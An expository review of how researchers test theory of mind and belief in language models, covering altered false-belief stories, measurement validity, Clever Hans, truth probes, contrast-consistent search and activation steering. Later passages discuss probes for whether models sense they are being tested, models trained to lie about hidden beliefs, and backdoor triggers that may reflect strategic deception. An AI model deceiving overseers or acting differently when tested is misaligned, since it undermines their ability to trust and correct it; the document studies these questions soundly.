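Suppose Sally is hungry, and you have no idea whether she thinks her sandwich is on the table or under the couch. You expect her to walk to the table 90 percent of the time if she thinks the sandwich is there, and 10 percent of the time if she thinks it is under the couch. If she walks to the table, you should be 90 percent confident that she thinks the sandwich is there.

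Others propose that people imagine what they would do in Sally's place, or that they read mental states fairly directly from visible features. Researchers don't agree on what *f* is, so it's hard to show that a model shares it. People also may not always use the same process. Most adults remember that 5 × 5 is 25 but have to work out 213 × 261, and they might recognize a Sally–Anne story without reasoning through it.

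According to Hu and colleagues, most evidence for theory of mind in models concerns whether their answers match people's, while most evidence against it is meant to show that models reach their answers by a different process. Both can be correct, because a model could match people on the classic stories but reach its answers in a way that fails when the story is changed to make the bag transparent.

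Altered stories measure only a model's answers, but those answers are evidence about the process behind them because different processes produce different answers. Researchers should therefore compare a model's answers with people's answers, not just with the answer key. If people often get the transparent-container story wrong, a model that always gets it right is less humanlike in that respect, even though it scores higher. Making the same mistakes as people on the same stories would be better evidence of a shared process.

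Hu and colleagues prefer tests built around the steps that any process for inferring mental states would need. One of their examples is BigToM, whose stories come from diagrams of how observations, desires and beliefs lead to actions, so that researchers can change one element at a time. But a model may pass such a test without following those steps. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results in which GPT-4o scored 98 percent on a corrected version of BigToM but only 59.5 percent on the reworded ToMi questions.

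### How much a score can support

Lin proposes a dual-validity framework for psychological research on language models. It combines a question from psychological testing, what a score means, with one from experimental research, what a study lets us conclude about causes. Both questions apply when researchers alter a story, because the model's answer is then a measurement of theory of mind as well as the outcome of an experiment.

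For the first question, Lin cites the strict condition that a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists in the subject and changes in it cause changes in the score. The responder that repeats the label has no estimate of Sam's belief, so its score varies with how often the label happens to match the right answer.

A test must also give stable results. Reliability ranges from 0 to 1, where 1 means no random error, and a measure's correlation with anything else can't be expected to exceed the square root of its reliability. With a reliability of 0.40, the limit is √0.40, or about 0.63. Results from a single prompt can be unstable. In Ullman's transparent-bag story, an extra space changed GPT-3.5's preferred answer. Running the same prompt again with random choice switched off doesn't reveal this instability, because the model will then give almost the same answer every time, whether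 or not a change in wording would alter it.

The second question is what changed between conditions. The phrase "recognizes what is inside" adds words as well as information, which is why Pi and colleagues needed their control about the label. Lin also warns against treating repeated answers from one model as if they came from different people. Running 14 scenarios 20 times gives 280 answers about only 14 situations. Pi and colleagues' statistical analysis allowed for differences between scenarios, which partly addresses this problem.

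The evidence researchers need depends on what they claim. To report that GPT-4 usually names the label in these stories, they need stable results across runs and wordings. To say that the model has or lacks theory of mind, they must also show that the score measures that ability. To use the model as a stand-in for human participants, they need its answers to match those of a particular group of people, including their mistakes. To claim that it shows how people reason, they need evidence about its internal processes as well.

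Lin uses Clever Hans to illustrate what he calls mechanistic substitution, where a subject produces the right answers through a different process from the one the test assumes. He says that in language models the substitute process is next-token prediction. But next-token prediction describes what a model outputs, and a model that kept careful track of who had seen what would also output tokens one at a time. Predicting tokens therefore doesn't show that a model has substituted another process. The altered stories are supposed to help find out whether it has.

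Lin also differs somewhat from Hu and colleagues on what future research should look for. Hu and colleagues want to compare a model's process with the human one. Lin would look for a computational analog of theory of mind, which does the same job in a model but may work differently. A model that reliably tracked what each character knew, by a method no human uses, would fail Hu and colleagues' comparison but could satisfy Lin.

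### Whether using a cue counts against having beliefs

Hans couldn't do arithmetic, but he responded to a head movement his questioner made when Hans had tapped enough times, and stopping then got him food. If he had beliefs at all, he may have had a correct one about the link between the movement and the food. The discovery of the cue changed what people could say he knew, but it didn't show that he knew nothing.

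The interpretationist view that Smolin and Wilder start from gives the same result. We can predict Hans's behavior much better by assuming that he expects food for stopping when the questioner moves than by assuming that he thinks 7 + 5 is 12. Only the first assumption still works when the questioner doesn't know the answer. A skeptic could reply that the movement merely triggered a habitual response, without Hans expecting food. That objection is fair, but it would apply to many trained animals, and identifying the cue doesn't show whether Hans expected food.

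Relying on cues can't in general rule out theory of mind, because people also have to infer each other's beliefs from cues, such as where someone was standing, which way she was facing and what she said. Sam's having read the label is normally a good cue, since people usually believe labels. The difference between a shortcut and theory of mind shows up when the cue suggests the wrong belief, as the label does when the bag is transparent. Someone with theory of mind should then disregard the label, at least after a careful reading.

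*Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks* describes a theory that children learn to reason about mental states partly from hearing verbs such as "think" and the complex sentences that contain them. On this theory, a pattern in language that researchers would normally control for could be a cause of the ability. If such patterns fully explained people's answers to a false-belief task, that would suggest theory of mind could in principle come from language alone. But Trott and colleagues found that what a character had seen affected people's answers beyond what word statistics could explain, so people seem to use something else as well.

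The altered stories test only beliefs about what somebody else thinks. A model that fails them may still have beliefs of its own, for example about whether a patient has kidney disease.

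## Can measurements taken inside a model be misled by cues?

Because a model's answers can depend on the wording of the question, who is asking and stories it has seen before, some researchers look for belief in the calculations that produce the answers. But measurements of a model's internal state can also give the right results because of an unintended cue.

### How a probe is trained

A language model processes text in a series of stages called layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from these numbers, such as whether a sentence is true.

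Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Collect statements known to be true or false, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya".
2. Feed each statement to the model and record the activations for its last word at one layer. Earlier words won't do, because their activations contain nothing about what comes after them.
3. Adjust the probe until its outputs match the true and false labels as closely as possible. The model itself doesn't change.
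4. Test the probe on new statements, ideally about a different subject.

The simplest kind is a linear probe:

P(true) = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the list of activations, w gives each activation a weight, b is a constant, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations. The further a statement's activations lie along this direction, the higher the probability the probe assigns to the statement being true.

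Azaria and Mitchell designed a set of more complex probes, which Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt for the model LLaMA 30B. The probes were 69 to 97 percent accurate on subjects left out of their training.

An accuracy of 82 percent means that a classifier can use something in the activations to sort 82 percent of these statements correctly. That could be a representation of truth, or anything else that correlates with truth in these statements, and the model may not use it at all. Levinstein and Herrmann give the analogy of an uncle who is always wrong about stock prices. You could forecast prices accurately by reversing his advice, but he wouldn't believe those forecasts.

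### Statements containing "not"

To find out what the probes had learned, Levinstein and Herrmann negated some of the statements, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would be about 50 percent accurate. The ranges cover three layers.

| Test statements | Original statements | Negated, no negations in training | Negated, some negations in training |
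|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

The probes in the last column were trained on the original version of every test statement and on negated statements about the other subject. They still did only slightly better than chance.

The scores of around 37 percent are below the roughly 50 percent that a probe would get if it had learned nothing relevant. We would expect scores below chance if the probes partly responded to whether the rest of the sentence was true and ignored the "not".

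Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes probably detected a property that matches truth only in sentences like those in the training data. It might be "true and contains no negation" or "true and commonly believed". More varied training data would rule out some of these properties. But researchers can train only on statements they can label with confidence, which tend to be widely accepted and easy to verify.

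### Searching for truth without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a method that needs no labels, called contrast-consistent search (CCS). If a model represents a statement as true, it should represent the opposite statement as false, and they expected few other features to behave this way. The method works as follows:

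1. Take a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and write it once with the answer "Yes" (x⁺) and once with the answer "No" (x⁻).
2. Record the model's activations for both versions.
3. Subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for the "No" versions. This is supposed to stop the probe from simply detecting which word came last.
4. Train a probe *p*, which gives each version a number between 0 and 1, to make this loss as small as possible on average:

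loss = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

5. Average p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), and answer "yes" if the result is above 0.5.

The first term is the consistency condition, which requires the two numbers to add up to 1. A probe could satisfy it by always giving 0.5, so the second term penalizes a lack of confidence. For example, if the probe gives 0.9 and 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If it gives 0.5 for both, the loss is 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

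The loss does not determine whether a high number from the probe means "true" or "false". Burns and colleagues scored the probe both ways and kept the better result, so its accuracy could not fall below 50 percent.

CCS was right 71.2 percent of the time on average, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own answers. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions in front of each prompt. Most models weren't affected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent. The accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. It looked as if the method could recover what a model knew even when its answers were wrong.

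### Random words and Alice's opinion

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the consistency condition doesn't single out truth. Let *h* be any yes-or-no feature of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, with a value of 1 or 0. Suppose a probe outputs *h* for the "Yes" version and 1 − *h* for the "No" version. Its loss is:

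[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min{h, 1 − h}² = 0

This is the lowest possible loss, and the probe's answers depend only on the number of letters. A second theorem extends the point to imperfect probes. For any probe and any way of sorting the questions, there is another probe that sorts them that way and has the same loss (in a slightly corrected version of the formula).

The theorems don't show that training would ever find such a probe, or that a model's activations contain the feature it needs. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mainly with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. In the first, each prompt asked whether a movie review was positive or negative, and they added "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. CCS accuracy on the reviews dropped to 50 percent, and many of the probes detected the added word perfectly.

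In the second experiment, the prompts described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, then assigned her a randomly chosen opinion of the review. The probes predicted Alice's opinion accurately but not whether the review was positive.

In a third experiment, the prompt did not state Alice's opinion of the text being classified, but it included solved examples in which she misclassified texts about companies because she disliked capitalism. On new texts, almost half of the CCS probes misclassified those about companies but did well on other topics. These probes differed from the successful ones only in their random starting values.

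The activations still contained information about the reviews, since a probe trained with labels worked well in every experiment. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) gives a plausible explanation. Subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the paired texts, but the next most prominent difference might not be knowledge.

Even that subtraction can fail. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried CCS on simple statements and their negations, it was only 50 to 57 percent accurate. At the last layer, the probe gave positive statements an average score of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04, so it had mostly learned to detect the negation.

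Farquhar and colleagues expect the problem to persist in better methods. Representing what various people believe helps a model predict text, and one person's beliefs are often about as consistent as the truth. But the researchers admit that their probes may not have tracked Alice's belief. The prompt gave her opinion and then a proposed answer, so the probes may have detected only whether the two words matched.

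### Accuracy on arbitrary labels

A probe can also succeed by memorizing its training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and trained the same kinds of probe on these labels. A probe could succeed at this control task only by memorizing each word's label.

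selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on arbitrary labels

A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real labels and 71.2 percent on the arbitrary ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent, a selectivity of only 4.5 points.

For an example about truth, suppose we have ten statements about each of 100 cities. The real label is whether the statement is true. For the control, we toss a coin for each city, so that every statement about Oslo might get a 1 and every statement about Lima a 0. We train on eight statements per city and test on the other two, with these invented results:

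| Probe | Real labels | Arbitrary labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 88% | 58% | 30 points |
| Neural network | 90% | 86% | 4 points |

The neural network is slightly more accurate, but it learns meaningless labels almost as well as real ones, so its 90 percent accuracy is weak evidence about how the model represents truth.

Suppose that, by accident, all the false statements contain the word "not" and none of the true ones do. A linear probe that detects this word would score 100 percent on the real labels. The word doesn't help predict the coin tosses, so the control score stays at 58 percent and selectivity rises to 42 points. The cue therefore makes the probe look better on both accuracy and selectivity.

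The control detects memorization but not cues in the statements, so *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of this field, seems to go too far in saying that high selectivity indicates that the model genuinely encodes the property. Low selectivity can also mislead. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that its probe would have ranked as the least selective by this measure, while the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

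Researchers can, however, design a control to test for a cue they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether an internal state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will work when researchers transplant it. Early states work more often than late ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One control therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

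### One concept and 36 pairs of prompts

Even without a cue in the test items, the result can depend on the prompts that researchers use to find a direction. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied attempts to measure whether a model represents that someone is testing it. Researchers record its activations on prompts that announce an evaluation and on prompts that describe ordinary use. The direction is the difference between the two averages:

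direction = mean(evaluation prompts) − mean(ordinary prompts)

They then test how well this direction separates new test items from ordinary requests. The usual measure, AUROC, is the chance that a random item from one group lies further along the direction than a random item from the other. Guessing gives 0.5. A model's score is the largest distance between its AUROC and 0.5 at any layer, so it ranges from 0 to 0.5.

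Noël wrote six ways to announce an evaluation and six ways to describe ordinary use, and combined them into 36 pairs. The tasks inside the prompts and the 400 items used for scoring were the same throughout. The main analysis covered four sizes of the model Qwen2.5. The table shows the models' scores for three pairs, all with the same announcement that human supervisors are watching a trial.

| Description of ordinary use | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with size |
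|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent partway through a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| A service answering requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher using the first pair would conclude that larger models are more aware of being tested, but would conclude the opposite using the third. Over all 36 pairs, the correlations ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, with 21 positive and 15 negative. Two published studies had disagreed about the sign, and both results fall within this range.

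Four models are very few for a correlation, and random scores would also have produced both positive and negative correlations. But when Noël split the scoring items into halves and calculated every pair's trend in each half, the two sets of trends correlated at 0.78, or 0.87 after correcting for the use of only half the items. The trend therefore depended consistently on the prompts. Six sizes of Qwen3 and four of OLMo-2 also showed both positive and negative correlations.

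Differences between models accounted for only 0.8 percent of the variance in the scores. Noël calculated that one pair of prompts ranks the models with a reliability of 0.018, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.80 is a conventional minimum. Unlimited scoring items would raise the reliability only to 0.021, while unlimited prompt pairs would raise it to 0.541. Noël suggests using at least nine pairs, but even that number assumes the models really differ as much as the published scores imply.

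The test items used for scoring were multiple-choice questions and the ordinary ones were real user requests, so a classifier that only counted words could separate them with an AUROC of 0.993. Noël also took prompts from one of the published studies and randomly swapped which member of each pair was labeled as the evaluation, which made the labels meaningless. Directions computed from these labels still reached 70 to 116 percent of the published scores.

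The other study's result weakened less. Its correlation between score and size across 15 models fell from 0.60 to 0.56 when Noël corrected for picking the best layer. Noël couldn't run the stronger check with meaningless directions on that study.

The main figures come from only one family of models, and the reliability estimates varied from 0.012 to 0.263 across families. Noël designed the 36 pairs, so they aren't a sample of what researchers would write. The paper tests a way of measuring, so its results don't rule out that models represent that they are being tested.

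The directions from different prompt pairs had an average cosine similarity of 0.37, where 1 means the same direction and unrelated directions would be close to 0. The pairs had something in common, but it could be the formal tone of the announcements. Researchers use the same method to find directions for truth, so truth directions may also depend on the prompts, but Noël didn't test this.

### Probes for what a character believes

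Researchers also use other probes to study what a model represents about someone else's belief. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) used stories such as one in which Noor, a barista, fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor either sees the swap or doesn't. The researchers added a statement about the pitcher and trained probes to detect whether the statement was true and whether Noor would believe it.

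| Story | Statement | True? | Does Noor believe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noor sees the swap | Almond milk | Yes | Yes |
| Noor sees the swap | Oat milk | No | No |
| Noor doesn't see the swap | Almond milk | Yes | No |
| Noor doesn't see the swap | Oat milk | No | Yes |

This design includes a true-belief control. A probe that detects only whether the statement is true gets Noor's belief right in two of the four cases. A linear probe limited to two separate facts, whether the statement is true and whether Noor saw the swap, could get at most three right.

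In Mistral-7B, most of the components that Zhu and colleagues probed did no better than chance on Noor's belief, but some in the middle layers exceeded 80 percent accuracy. This suggests the model had already combined the two facts. But it could have done so in a shallow way, by connecting the words "does not see" with the first kind of milk in the story.

Bortoletto and colleagues found in 2024 that representations of the facts form in the earliest layers and representations of a character's belief form only in intermediate layers, according to *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026). The book *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that belief representations become more reliable in larger models and after training to follow instructions. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) describes similar probes in a model that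 also processes video.

### Changing the activations

Researchers can test whether a model uses what a probe reads by changing the activations and seeing whether the answers change. Zhu and colleagues pushed the activations in the direction that stood for "the character believes this, but it is false" and, for comparison, in random directions. The last column counts only scenarios where the model answered both the true-belief and the false-belief version correctly.

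| Model and change | True belief | False belief | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, none | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Mistral-7B, random direction | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| Mistral-7B, belief direction | 85% | 66% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-7B, none | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-7B, random direction | 72% | 49% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-7B, belief direction | 63% | 74% | 38% |

Mistral improved a lot on the strictest measure. DeepSeek's score on false beliefs rose by 27 points, but it got both versions right no more often than it did with a random change. The intervention may mostly have made DeepSeek more likely to say that characters are mistaken.

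The comparison with random directions shows that not just any disturbance has this effect, which a probe's accuracy can't show. But an intervention doesn't identify what the direction represents. If a model answers these questions by reacting to the words "does not see", strengthening that reaction would also change its answers.

Steele and colleagues made more specific changes to activations. They gave models sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue" and asked what color Anna thinks it is. As the model was answering, they replaced a small part of its activations with those from a matching item about a red cup, and the answer changed to red. Every false-belief item mentioned two colors, so the model could not succeed by copying the only color in the text. They also randomized the order of the clauses.

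Copying the same part of the activations also changed the models' answers about the cup's real color, almost as strongly. So this part held a color but didn't mark it as Anna's belief. A probe there could correctly read what color Anna thinks the cup is every time, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that this part represented belief.

A different part of the activations, at the end of the question, separated belief from reality. Changing it switched the answer between the color Anna believed and the real one, without bringing in a color from the other item. The result held in Qwen, Mistral and OLMo-2 models. The researchers also removed this part during ordinary runs and found that the models normally relied on it. But the experiments used only a few sentence templates and didn't ask what Anna would do.

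### Whether the model itself believes something

Probes for a model's own beliefs are also hard to check, because nobody has an independent record of what the model believes. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tried to create one using 13 models trained to say the opposite of what they believed, and verified their hidden beliefs from their written reasoning. Two kinds of activation probe had worked reasonably well on models that were only told to lie, but both did much worse on these 13.

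A judge that read the models' reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney had selected beliefs that were visible in that reasoning. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors can't support confident claims about what models believe.

Smith and Chughtai (2025) question whether researchers can always assign such labels. Suppose developers train a model to misbehave whenever it sees a trigger phrase. The model might be deceiving people strategically, or the phrase might set off something like a conditioned reflex. A probe that detects the behavior doesn't show which is happening, just as finding Hans's cue didn't show whether he expected food.

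Levinstein and Herrmann don't conclude from the failed probes that models lack beliefs. They argue that a program that only predicts the next token could still have beliefs, because keeping track of what is true may help it predict text. They consider it largely an empirical question whether a model does this.

The philosopher Harding proposed three conditions for an internal pattern to represent something. The pattern must carry information about that thing, the model must use the pattern, and the pattern must be capable of misrepresenting the thing. Researchers usually train probes to match the facts, which conflicts with the third condition. If a model believes a false statement, a probe for belief should output "true", but this training counts that output as an error.
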